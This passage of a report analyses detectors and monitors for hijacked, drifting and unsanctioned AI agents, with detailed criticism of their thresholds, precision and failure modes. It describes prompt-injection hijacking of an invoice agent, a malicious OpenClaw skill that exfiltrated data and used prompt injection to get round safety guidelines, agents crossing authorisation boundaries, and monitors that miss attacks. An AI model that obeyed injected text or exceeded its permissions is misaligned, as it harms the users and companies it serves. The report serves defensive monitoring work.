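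Rath gives no false-alarm rate or other justification for the 0.75 threshold. The baseline is also only 20 interactions, so an unusual first 20 would affect every later reading. If a simple average of those 20 is compared with an average of 50 recent interactions, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/20 + 1/50, and over 70% of it comes from the baseline.

The paper reports that task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifted ones, while human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Both results come from Rath's simulation, not from deployed agents. The intervention result is also partly circular, because Rath classes a system as drifted when its index is below 0.70, and the index includes the rate of human intervention.

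Collecting these measurements is still reasonable, but a security team would learn more from twelve separate charts than from a single weighted sum, especially if it needed to find out quickly why an alert went off.

### Measuring text instead of actions

Some drift detectors examine user prompts instead of tool calls. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents software for coding agents that scores each prompt a user sends. The software converts the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors for 60 short "anchor" texts, 25 describing good practice and 35 describing mistakes. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good anchors minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones.

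If the score falls below −0.032, or the prompt is very similar to a single bad anchor, the software adds a warning to the agent's input. Wang chose these thresholds using 100 invented prompts, half of them labelled as deviations, and measured the paper's best result, an AUC of 0.92, on the same prompts. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

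The AUC of 0.92 is too favourable. It rose from 0.84 when Wang added ten anchors based on prompts that the software had misclassified in the same test, and Wang acknowledges that this contaminates the figure. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test Wang writes that the results will follow. In an earlier step, rewriting the anchors from general maxims to first-person descriptions of tasks raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79, which shows how sensitive the method is to wording.

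More fundamentally, the software measures what a person asks for, not what the agent does. A clerk's request to process the morning's invoices gets the same score whether the agent drafts ordinary payments or exports the supplier list. The software also compares requests with texts written in advance, so the score doesn't measure change from the agent's past behaviour. It may still be useful as a reminder. Wang tested the warnings on six models with 20 prompts each and found no significant overall effect, though the models became somewhat better at refusing to invent past agreements. That was one of four behaviours tested, and four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

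Narayanan and Nagaraj measure drift in the reasoning an agent writes before each action. They argue that an agent's outputs can stay stable while the reasons for them change. For example, an agent might continue to approve 73% of loan applications but for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit. Their software converts each piece of reasoning into a vector, averages the vectors from the approved baseline, and compares that average with the average from the latest 100 runs. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages, so 0 means that they point in the same direction.

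Their threshold is better justified than Rath's or Wang's. The software repeatedly draws two samples from approved runs, one the size of the baseline and one the size of the recent window, and records the drift score between them. It then sets the threshold so that normal agents exceed it at a chosen rate, such as 5% for the riskiest tier. A score above the threshold prompts a human review, and a score above 1.5 times the threshold takes the agent offline.

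The threshold should be set using the same sample sizes as the real comparison. A simpler method sets it by splitting 500 baseline runs into halves and comparing them. The variation in that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, while the real comparison, between 500 runs and 100, gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Normal scores are therefore about 50% higher than the ones used to set the threshold. In the paper's simulation, this mistake flagged about 90% of normal top-tier agents instead of the intended 5%.

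With matched samples, the software separated 10 normal agents from 7 that had drifted. The normal agents scored between 0.6 and 0.9 times their thresholds, and the drifted agents scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times theirs. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested only the arithmetic, since they ran no language model and used random vectors instead of real reasoning. They also injected only large drift, so the test did not cover small or gradual changes.

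The monitor flagged none of the 10 normal agents, but one repetition without a false alarm is weak evidence about how often false alarms occur. At the false-alarm rates the authors chose, a correctly calibrated monitor would flag at least one of those agents in about 45% of repetitions.

The method does not measure actions either, so it could miss an invoice agent that writes its usual explanation but drafts a payment to the wrong account. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its output, and they present their score as an addition to other tests. Their software also needs a new baseline whenever the model changes, and they would suspend the agent until that baseline exists.

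Hafez and colleagues try to avoid needing a healthy baseline by measuring how much each message helps to predict the next. When they replaced responses with others from the same conversation, the measure fell by 87% to 92%, so it is sensitive to broken exchanges. They did not test an alert threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

### Fixed rules for sequences of actions

A company can also define bad sequences of actions in advance. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, software that uses this approach to monitor agents as they fix bugs. LivePlan is deterministic, so the same trace always gives the same result, and it uses no language model to detect problems.

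LivePlan records the agent's steps as a graph and as a sequence of phases. In the graph, each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order, so an arrow back to an earlier point means the agent has repeated an action. The phases include finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code and testing the result. LivePlan applies ten rules to these records to detect problems. For example, a missing test phase breaks the plan, and a repeated cycle of actions suggests that the agent is stuck.

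The software checks each action before the agent carries it out. It blocks serious departures, such as submitting an untested fix, but stops blocking after five in a row to avoid stalling the agent. It allows less serious ones, such as searching the code for a long time. In both cases the agent receives advice, some ready-made and some written by a second language model.

Unlike the text-based methods, LivePlan measures actions. Its designers set the thresholds partly by judgement and partly from data. The limit of seven steps in one phase is based on unmonitored runs, where the longest phase averaged 5.64 steps for solved problems and 7.61 for unsolved ones. Those averages are close, so many successful runs probably exceed the limit and many failures stay below it. The researchers did not set the limit to achieve a particular false-alarm rate.

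LivePlan raised the bug-fix rate by 5 to 15 percentage points across three models and two sets of problems. On the harder set, a version that asked the second model for advice every five steps, instead of using rules to decide when, had a rate 2 to 5 points lower than LivePlan's. This is good evidence that the rules identify useful moments to intervene, but none of the agents was under attack, so it is not evidence about security.

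Liu and colleagues define drift differently, as a deviation from common expectations, including the agent's plan, so an agent can drift in its first run. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word in a similar way, and its drift rate is the share of runs in which an agent crosses any of several predefined boundaries. The paper includes only tasks in which at least two of eight trial runs crossed a boundary, so the rate is useful for comparing models on difficult tasks but does not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

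Rules of this kind would suit the invoice agent. Its plan is to read the message, query the ledger and then draft the payment, and software could block any draft that doesn't follow a ledger query. Such a rule needs no baseline, so it works on the first run and would also catch an agent that had skipped the check since its first day.

A rule may flag normal behaviour as a fault. In runs without monitoring, 86% of attempts on the harder set of bugs and 78% on the easier set showed at least one of LivePlan's ten kinds of drift, yet the strongest model still solved 74% of the easier set. Such false alarms are acceptable when the only response is a line of advice to a coding agent. If each alert went to a security analyst, analysts would be investigating most of a company's agents most of the time.

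## How reliable behavioural alerts are

An alert takes up an analyst's time whether or not it is right. How often alerts are right depends on both the detector and how many sessions attackers hijack, where a session is one run of an agent from start to finish. Most companies don't know how many of their sessions are hijacked.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alerts

Let *π* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* sessions, attackers hijack *πN*, and the detector flags *rπN* of those. It also flags *f*(1 − *π*)*N* harmless sessions. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

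precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

A detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, then 1,000 sessions include 20 hijacked ones, and the detector flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless sessions, so its precision is 16/65, or about 0.25. If attackers hijack only 0.1% of sessions, then 10,000 sessions include 10 hijacked ones. The detector flags 8 of them and about 500 harmless sessions, so its precision is about 0.016, and an analyst would have to open about 63 alerts on average to find one attack.

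The table gives the precision of detectors with a recall of 0.80.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |

The same formula is easier to reason with as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = *π*/(1 − *π*) × *r*/*f*.

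This detector catches 80% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so an alert multiplies the odds of a hijacking by 16. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, the odds rise from 1:49 to 16:49, which means about 25% of alerts are correct. Catching every hijacking would raise that share only to 29%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 62%. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag at most 1.6% of harmless sessions, or about 0.08% if only 0.1% of sessions were hijacked.

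Published precision figures usually assume more attacks than this. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, reports that a language model acting as judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision was therefore 0.60 at the test set's rogue rate of 8.1%, which the paper calls realistic, but would be 0.26 at a rate of 2%. A pattern-based guard in the same test had a recall of 86% but also flagged 78% of harmless runs. Its precision was 0.089, hardly better than the 0.081 that a company would get by flagging every run. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) finds the same effect when GPT-4.1 judges whether a model's output hides a manipulative intention. Precision is high when half the samples hide one but falls sharply when only 5% do.

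### How one trace detector works

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) describes a detector that learns an agent's normal traces and flags those that differ. The detector uses only the tool calls, their inputs and their outputs, which a company can record at a network gateway without seeing the agent's prompts.

One test agent helps patients find the right hospital department. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, queries a triage tool for the departments that suit the patient's symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch their checklists in either order. A detector that memorised whole traces would treat each order as a different behaviour.

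TraceAegis therefore sorts the tools into levels. It starts from the earliest position where each tool appears in any normal trace, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces. The keyword tool is at the first level, the triage tool at the second and the department tools at the third. TraceAegis then splits each trace into units containing one tool from each level, such as *keywords, triage, orthopaedics*.

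Next, a language model turns each unit into a rule with conditions. If a patient with knee pain goes to orthopaedics in one trace and a patient with arm pain does in another, the merged rule is that knee or arm pain can lead to orthopaedics.

A new trace has to pass two checks. The structural check tests whether each of its units has appeared before. If so, a language model runs the semantic check, which tests whether the conditions in the rule hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic would pass the structural check but fail the semantic one. If the invoice agent made an export instead of the usual payment draft, it would fail the structural check. If it drafted a payment after the ledger showed no matching order, it should fail the semantic check.

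The researchers tested the hospital agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half the abnormal traces had a new sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence that made no sense. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis had a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963 on the hospital agent. The same model without TraceAegis had a recall of 0.777. TraceAegis's precision fell to 0.650 when it did not split traces into units.

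The reported scores are consistent with a test that used equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. At that rate, precision would be about 0.37 if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions and 0.03 if they hijacked 0.1%. With the smaller language model, Gemma-3-27B, the scores imply a false-positive rate of about 36%, and precision would be only 0.05 if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions.

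In a test on a technology company's agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, TraceAegis also detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences created by the company's own testers. This is encouraging evidence about recall on a real system, but the paper gives no false-positive rate for the test, so readers can't tell how reliable the alerts would be in daily use.

### Detectors under less favourable conditions

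In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, including the one for TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that also included normal activity, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations never tested the detector on a second source of data, and the other five did so only in part.

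The researchers then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 artificial sessions in five fields, including email and banking. They also used recordings from AgentDojo of five language models working as agents. The agent was hijacked in 2,294 of these recordings, and the other 392 were harmless. Every detector scored each session after it had finished, using a threshold chosen before the test.

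#### Rare attacks

The main measure of a detector in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (the AUC described earlier). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUROC compares hijacked sessions with harmless ones in pairs, so it does not depend on how rare attacks are.

The table shows the results on AgentDrift, with precision and alerts calculated for a 2% attack rate.

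| What the detector reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| General behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| General behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| The full text of each step | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | at least 0.771 | 15 |

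The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raises about 12 false alerts for every correct one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, about 4 in every 1,000 of its alerts would be correct.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks. The same detector flagged 39% of these but only 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if the rest were ordinary and 0.039 if the rest were hard negatives. An invoice agent that exports files for auditors and changes suppliers' bank details produces many hard negatives.

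The text detector's strong score reflects how the AgentDrift benchmark was built more than how well the detector recognises hijacking. The benchmark's generator used a different template for each category of session. The token "2026", for instance, occurred in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. Companies can't expect the year to be missing from real attacks.

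#### New tools

Companies keep giving agents new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in a test set that use tools the detector saw in training. When they hid a growing share of the tool names, the ranking of the detectors changed.

The detector that uses the order of tools did best at full coverage. With no coverage, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the simple detector that ignores tool names stayed at 0.830. The rankings reversed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the detector that scores best on a standard test may be the worst choice once about half of the calls go to new tools. The order-based detector's false alarms also rose, from 4.5% of harmless sessions at full coverage to 74% at none.

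Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the unknown-tool symbol during training is a simple remedy for much of this, because it teaches the detector how to treat that symbol. With no familiar tools, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. A buyer should ask whether a vendor trains its detector this way, and what happens to its alerts in the week after an agent gets a new tool.

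#### A second benchmark

No detector trained on AgentDrift could tell hijacked sessions from harmless ones in AgentDojo. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520, all within the margin of error of chance (0.5). Detectors of the same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the two kinds of session can be told apart, but training on AgentDrift did not teach the detectors how.

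One monitor, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. Meta released it as part of its LlamaFirewall software. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions so far to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It needs no training on examples of attacks. Running on Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Its built-in decision rule flagged 90% of hijacked sessions but also 17% of harmless ones, so if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.096.

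Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, improved the monitor's precision on only one benchmark, AgentDojo. Precision there was 0.320, but with only 392 harmless sessions, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift, the monitor flagged 31% of harmless sessions and its precision was 0.054. Checking whether an action serves the user's request seems to be a better basis for detection than learning patterns specific to one dataset, but Abbasi and colleagues point out that their study design cannot prove this.

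These results have other substantial limits. AgentDrift is artificial and comes from one generator, and the transfer test covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction. One model produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions. Meta evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so its score there may be inflated, and the researchers ran it without its usual input filter. They tested their own detectors and a copy of one published design, so the numbers do not apply directly to the eleven products and prototypes they audited. The 2% attack rate is also an assumption. Attackers can adapt to a detector they know about, but neither this study nor ten of the eleven audited evaluations tested this.

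### What fits into ten false alarms a day

A company that doesn't know its attack rate can still decide how many false alarms its analysts can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares detection methods on that basis. It ranks each method's alerts by score, goes down the list until it reaches ten false positives a day, and counts the attacks found by that point.

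The test environment is a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 people, 23 services and about 415,000 log events a day. It includes 26 types of attack and legitimate work that resembles them, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups. The subjects are people, services and running code, not AI agents specifically, but an agent with its own account would look much like a service in these logs.

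| Method | Attacks found at its own threshold | False positives a day at that threshold | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures of known bad events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Behaviour baselines flag anything new or unusually large for a person, service or device, such as a service's first connection to an outside address. Most of these events are harmless, so investigating them uses up the budget before the analysts reach many attacks.

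Graph fusion takes the same signals, adds those from the tuned rules, and raises an alert only when enough evidence collects around one identity. A signal of weight *w* changes the identity's risk *r* (here a risk score, not recall) to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

The software gives less weight to rules that fire often, so a rule that fires ten times a day counts half as much as one that almost never fires. The risk it assigns halves every six hours. Each signal passes 40% of its weight to linked identities, unless the link goes through something with more than 150 connections, such as a service that everybody uses.

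Suppose the invoice agent exports a file to a new address, a signal of weight 0.5, so its risk rises from 0 to 0.5. Its service account then opens an unusual folder, a signal of weight 0.6, of which 0.24 passes to the agent and raises its risk to 0.62. A third signal, of weight 0.3, raises the risk to 0.73, which is above the limit of 0.7, so an analyst gets one alert instead of three.

The links account for part of the gain. When Canale removed them but kept the signals, the share of attacks found within the budget fell from 81% to 62% for attacks that crossed several layers of the infrastructure, and from 66% to 63% for other attacks. The odds formula suggests why combining signals works. If two independent alerts each multiplied the odds by 16, they would turn odds of 1 to 49 into 256 to 49, a precision of 84%. Real signals often share a cause, such as a software update, so the true gain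 is smaller.

The 71% is a best case, because every system in the simulation keeps logs and complete tables show which person owns which device. At its own threshold, tuned graph fusion found 97% of the attack types that existed when Canale tuned the rules and 30% of those he wrote afterwards. In a version with ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, a related fusion method found 32% of attacks within the budget, down from 62%.

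The simulation also has about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. If there were one attack a month, ten false positives a day and a recall of 71% would mean about 420 false alerts for each attack found.

#### Real logs

Results on real logs were much worse. The Los Alamos National Laboratory published 58 days of login records, containing more than a billion events, that include intrusions by authorised testers. Behaviour baselines found 37% of the 169 test cases, with 32,000 false positives a day. They found none when limited to ten or a hundred false positives a day. Only one alert in the study detected the testers within those limits. It came from fusion combined with a neural network that scores links between accounts and machines, and its evidence covered 19 of the cases.

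Graph fusion caught all three labelled attacks in a US defence research programme's recordings of activity inside a single computer, but it produced 109 false positives a day. No method caught any of the attacks with ten or fewer false positives a day.

Canale's explanation, that fusion has nothing to combine when it only has login records, is plausible. The testers' logins looked like the millions of legitimate logins in which someone uses a machine for the first time. Fusion did better on a dataset of simulated office workers with several kinds of log, where it found about half as many insiders as behaviour baselines did, but with a fiftieth of the false positives. The case for fusion therefore still rests on simulations. A company that wants to try it should first check that its logs connect each agent to its accounts, tools and owner.

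### Language models as a filter for alerts

Many vendors propose using a language model to read alerts first and close the false ones. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly when half were real, and 34 of 35 when five were real. But it recognised only four of those five, and with so few cases, the true share of real alerts it catches could be anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

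In Canale's simulation, Gemini models closed about 90% of the false alerts, reducing them from 33 a day to about 3. They also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected (31% to 44%), so those attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue. A vendor who advertises only the drop in false alerts would be leaving out the share of detected attacks that were lost, which is more important.

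The losses shrank when fixed rules limited what the model could close. In Canale's recommended design, rare and severe signals and all alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst. The model can close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the earlier stages detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on that output, and none were lost. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

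This result is partly luck. The model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had also triggered another alert that stayed open. In three new periods, the model missed four attacks. It is sensible to use such a filter to close low-risk alerts and rank the others, with a person regularly reading a sample of the closed alerts.

### When an unreliable alert is worth acting on

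Alerts with a precision of 0.076, or about one correct alert in 13, can still be worth investigating when checking is easy and missing a real problem would do serious harm. People act on worse odds under those conditions. For example, it makes sense to check when a smoke alarm goes off, even though cooking causes most alarms.

Let *p* be the precision, *L* the loss that a pause would avoid if the alert is correct, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless session. Pausing pays on average when

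*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At a precision of 0.076, the right-hand side is 12.2, the number of false alerts for each correct one. If holding an invoice while a clerk checks it costs €20, holding is worthwhile when a hijacking would cost more than about €244. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that can ask a person for help, which is to ask when asking costs less than the probability of an error times the cost of a wrong action.

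*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, expresses the balance as a break-even false-alarm rate, the cost saved by stopping real failures divided by the extra cost of a false alarm. For hijacked sessions this becomes

*f*\* = *πrL* / ((1 − *π*)*C*).

Suppose a stopped hijacking saves €1,000, a false stop costs €20 and recall is 0.771. At an attack rate of 2%, the detector could flag up to 79% of harmless sessions without losing money. At 0.1%, the limit is 3.9%. Abbasi and colleagues' detector, with a false-positive rate of 19.2%, would pay for itself in the first case and lose money in the second. A company should do this calculation for several attack rates, including a very low one.

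The calculation assumes that somebody has time to check every alert. At 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, one invoice agent would produce about 7 alerts a day, and a hundred such agents would produce about 680. At five minutes each, checking those 680 alerts would take about 57 hours a day.

Whether the pause can still prevent harm also matters. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested score sessions only after they finish, so for them *L* covers only later harm.

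The value of a pause also depends on what happens next. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) studies alarms that restart coding agents when they seem likely to fail. It shows mathematically that a monitor with a fixed accuracy of 90% can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how likely the new attempt is to succeed. In recorded runs, restarting appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 points, but all of that gain came from a single failed attempt. Restarting lowered another model's success rate by 42 points. None of these agents was under attack, but the same concern applies to the invoice agent. Restarting it on the same malicious invoice would give the attacker a second try, so someone has to set the invoice aside first.

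*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate, and with it the precision. Suppose 100 of the invoice agent's 1,000 monthly runs export a file or change bank details, and those 100 include 15 of the 20 hijacked runs. The base rate in that group is 15%, and the detector's precision rises from 0.076 to about 0.41. The company would need another way to catch the other five hijackings. Harmless runs in that group probably also resemble attacks more often, so the real improvement would be smaller.

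### Choosing a response

Stronger responses avoid more harm but cost more when the alert is false. Each response breaks even at a precision of *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of responding to a false alert and *L* is the loss avoided by responding to a true one. The costs below are invented for the invoice agent, and a company would have to estimate its own.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Loss avoided if it is correct | Break-even precision |
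| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the trace later that day | €5 | €400 | 1.2% |
| Hold this run's payments and exports until a clerk checks them | €20 | €1,000 | 2.0% |
| Pause the agent until an analyst has investigated | €300 | €3,000 | 9.1% |
| Revoke all its access and issue new credentials | €2,500 | €4,000 | 38% |

At a precision of 0.016, reading the trace is the only worthwhile response. At 0.076, holding the run is the best choice, gaining about €58 per alert on average, while pausing the whole agent would lose about €49. At 0.25, pausing the agent is the best choice. Revoking access makes sense only when other evidence supports the alert, for example when the supplier says on the phone that its bank account has not changed. Once an analyst has confirmed a hijacking, the detector's precision no longer matters, and the company should revoke access immediately.

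Responding to alerts automatically saves time but leads to more mistakes. In Canale's simulation, software that acted on a language model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, typically within 9 minutes. People who reviewed every alert contained 32, typically within 29 minutes, but had to do 76 reviews a day instead of 6. Two of the software's 16 daily actions affected legitimate work. An automatic hold on one payment is easy to reverse, but revoking an agent's access at the end of the month could stop every supplier's payment, so a person should make that decision.

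Analysts should investigate drift alerts in a different order, because a lasting change often has a harmless explanation that somebody in the company already knows. They should first look for a new model, tool, instruction or kind of task on the date when the behaviour changed. If they find one, they should check that the new behaviour is acceptable and then record a new baseline. If they don't, they should read a sample of traces that contain the changed action, starting with the earliest.

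What an agent is allowed to do during an investigation should depend on which of its actions has changed. Even a small rise in the invoice agent's exports may be harmful, while a large change in how often it queries the ledger may be harmless. Narayanan and Nagaraj would nonetheless take an agent offline because of a high drift score alone. The agent can keep working if the change is extra ledger queries. If there are unexplained exports or changes to bank details, the company should require a person to approve those actions and let the agent carry on with the rest.

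## What makes an agent unsanctioned and how common such agents are

A company can monitor the invoice agent because it knows the agent exists. A clerk in the same department may be running another agent that has no inventory entry, no baseline and nobody to read its alerts.

An unsanctioned agent uses an organisation's data, devices or access without its approval. Approval has to cover five things, and an agent is unsanctioned if any of them is missing:

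- the tool, including the edition and the kind of account;
- the use, such as drafting payments;
- the data the agent may read or send elsewhere;
- the permissions it holds;
- the owner, a named person who answers for it.

The shorter definition of shadow AI given earlier, AI use outside approved systems and processes, matches the one Professional Security attributes to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It works for a tool that was clearly never approved, but it doesn't specify how much an approval covers.

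### Four borderline cases

| Case | What the company approved | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk uses an approved assistant through a personal account | The product | Approval of the account, the data and the permissions |
| An update adds an agent to the accounting software | The software as it was before | Approval of the new use and permissions |
| An approved coding agent builds another agent | The coding agent | Approval of anything about the new agent |
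| The invoice agent's owner leaves the company | Everything, at the time | An owner |

The company's contract, its limits on what the provider may keep, and its logs usually apply only to company accounts, so they don't cover an employee's personal account even when the product is on the approved list. In a survey of 2,000 people by the security vendor BlackFog, about 34% said they used free versions of AI tools that their company had approved (Milburn, 2026, *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace*).

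Software updates can create an unsanctioned agent without any employee breaking a rule. Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company*, gives the example of a marketing manager who switches on an AI feature in software the company already pays for. An automatic update can switch on such a feature without anyone clicking. If the new feature can change ledger records, someone has to review it or switch it off.

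In the third case, a clerk asks the approved coding agent for help with supplier reminders. The agent writes a 40-line script that sends new reminders to a language model every night and emails the replies. The script is also an agent, and nobody has reviewed what it reads or sends. A helper that shares the coding agent's access and log, and that the agent starts and stops within one run, can reasonably count as part of the coding agent. The script needs its own approval because it keeps running after the coding agent has finished.

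An agent whose owner has left is the hardest case, because it is in the inventory and all its settings are as approved. It would not be shadow AI under the NCSC's definition. But the company approved an agent that had someone responsible for it, and now no one is. The company should name a new owner by a set date or stop the agent.

### Unknown is not the same as unapproved

| | Approved | Not approved |
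| --- | --- | --- |
| **In the inventory** | The invoice agent | A trial agent that is waiting for a decision |
| **Not in the inventory** | An agent that the finance director approved by email | The clerk's reminder script |

Many definitions of shadow AI merge approval and oversight. *What is shadow AI?*, an IBM explainer (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024), describes it as use without the IT department's "formal approval or oversight". The finance director's agent might have approval but no oversight, while the trial agent might have oversight but no approval.

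An agent can be approved but missing from the company's inventory. Discovery software can identify unlisted agents by comparing what it finds with the inventory, but this comparison doesn't show whether someone approved them elsewhere. Suppose it finds 60 unlisted agents, and 45 of them have approvals in somebody's email. The company needs to add those 45 to the inventory and decide what to do about each of the other 15. Reporting all 60 as violations would be unfair to the people who asked permission.

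### Why employees adopt agents themselves

Most employees who adopt unsanctioned services want to get their work done. ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* quotes the NCSC's explanation that employees adopt new services when security policies cannot meet business needs, before their employer has assessed the services or provided an alternative. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* also mentions unclear policies.

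Canale and Soulis describe two typical people who introduce unsanctioned agents, neither of whom tries to hide them. One installs an agent to be more productive, often without knowing that a policy exists. The other is a developer or analyst who writes an agent, which has no product name or installer.

Employees may not report an agent even if they are not hiding it. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Ignorance of the rules cannot fully explain this behaviour. A contributed TechRadar article by a director at the company Resilience cites an UpGuard report in which nearly 90% of security professionals used unapproved AI tools at work.

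### How agents differ from chatbots and older shadow IT

Shadow IT is any technology that employees use without the IT department's approval, such as a personal file-sharing account. Employees choose what to put into such an account or an unapproved chatbot, so a clerk who pastes in one invoice sends only that invoice outside the company. But if the clerk connects an agent to a mailbox, the agent can read every message in it.

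An agent also acts with the user's access, including access the user inherited and never needed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits a weakness in an agent could gain access to the same data, services and privileges as the agent. A chatbot with no connections does not carry this risk.

Unsanctioned agents partly resemble older shadow IT. Employees have long written spreadsheet macros and scripts that run with the employee's access and that nobody approved. Unlike a macro, which follows the steps its author wrote, an agent chooses its steps after reading text that may come from a stranger. It can also write new scripts.

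### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that spread very quickly in early 2026. According to a TechRadar contributor, it collected 145,000 GitHub stars within weeks. Its developers first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot, as Advantex's *Shadow AI* notes, so a search for only "OpenClaw" can miss older copies.

OpenClaw users can add extensions, called skills, that other users publish in a public repository. Cisco researchers tested the top-ranked skill and found that it was in effect malware. It ran shell commands that silently sent data to an attacker's server, and it used prompt injection to get around the agent's safety guidelines. Users had downloaded it thousands of times. Within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular, the repository had received at least 230 malicious skills. An audit by Kaspersky found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. China banned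 OpenClaw from government systems.

All these figures come second-hand from one opinion article, but they show why a company needs to review each skill separately as well as approving the tool. If a company approved OpenClaw and a clerk then added the top-ranked skill, OpenClaw would still be on the approved list even though the skill was sending data to a stranger.

The case is weak evidence of how many companies have the problem. A GitHub star is more like a bookmark than an installation, and many of the people who downloaded the malicious skill may have run it at home.

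### How common unsanctioned agents are

The most widely quoted figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft sells AI assistants to employers, and it commissioned or conducted research on the consumer tools that compete with them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines data from almost a hundred contributors, but Verizon sells security services. IBM (2026), which sells products that the findings favour, sponsored and analysed a Ponemon Institute study of 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) advertises a report by a company that sells AI security. The figure for MCP servers that Canale and Soulis cite comes from another security vendor.

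| Publisher | Figure | Population | What it counts | Agents or chatbots? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, via ITPro | 71% | UK employees | People who have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | Not separated; probably mostly chatbots |
| Verizon | 45% | Employees on company devices | Regular users of AI, authorised or not | Not separated |
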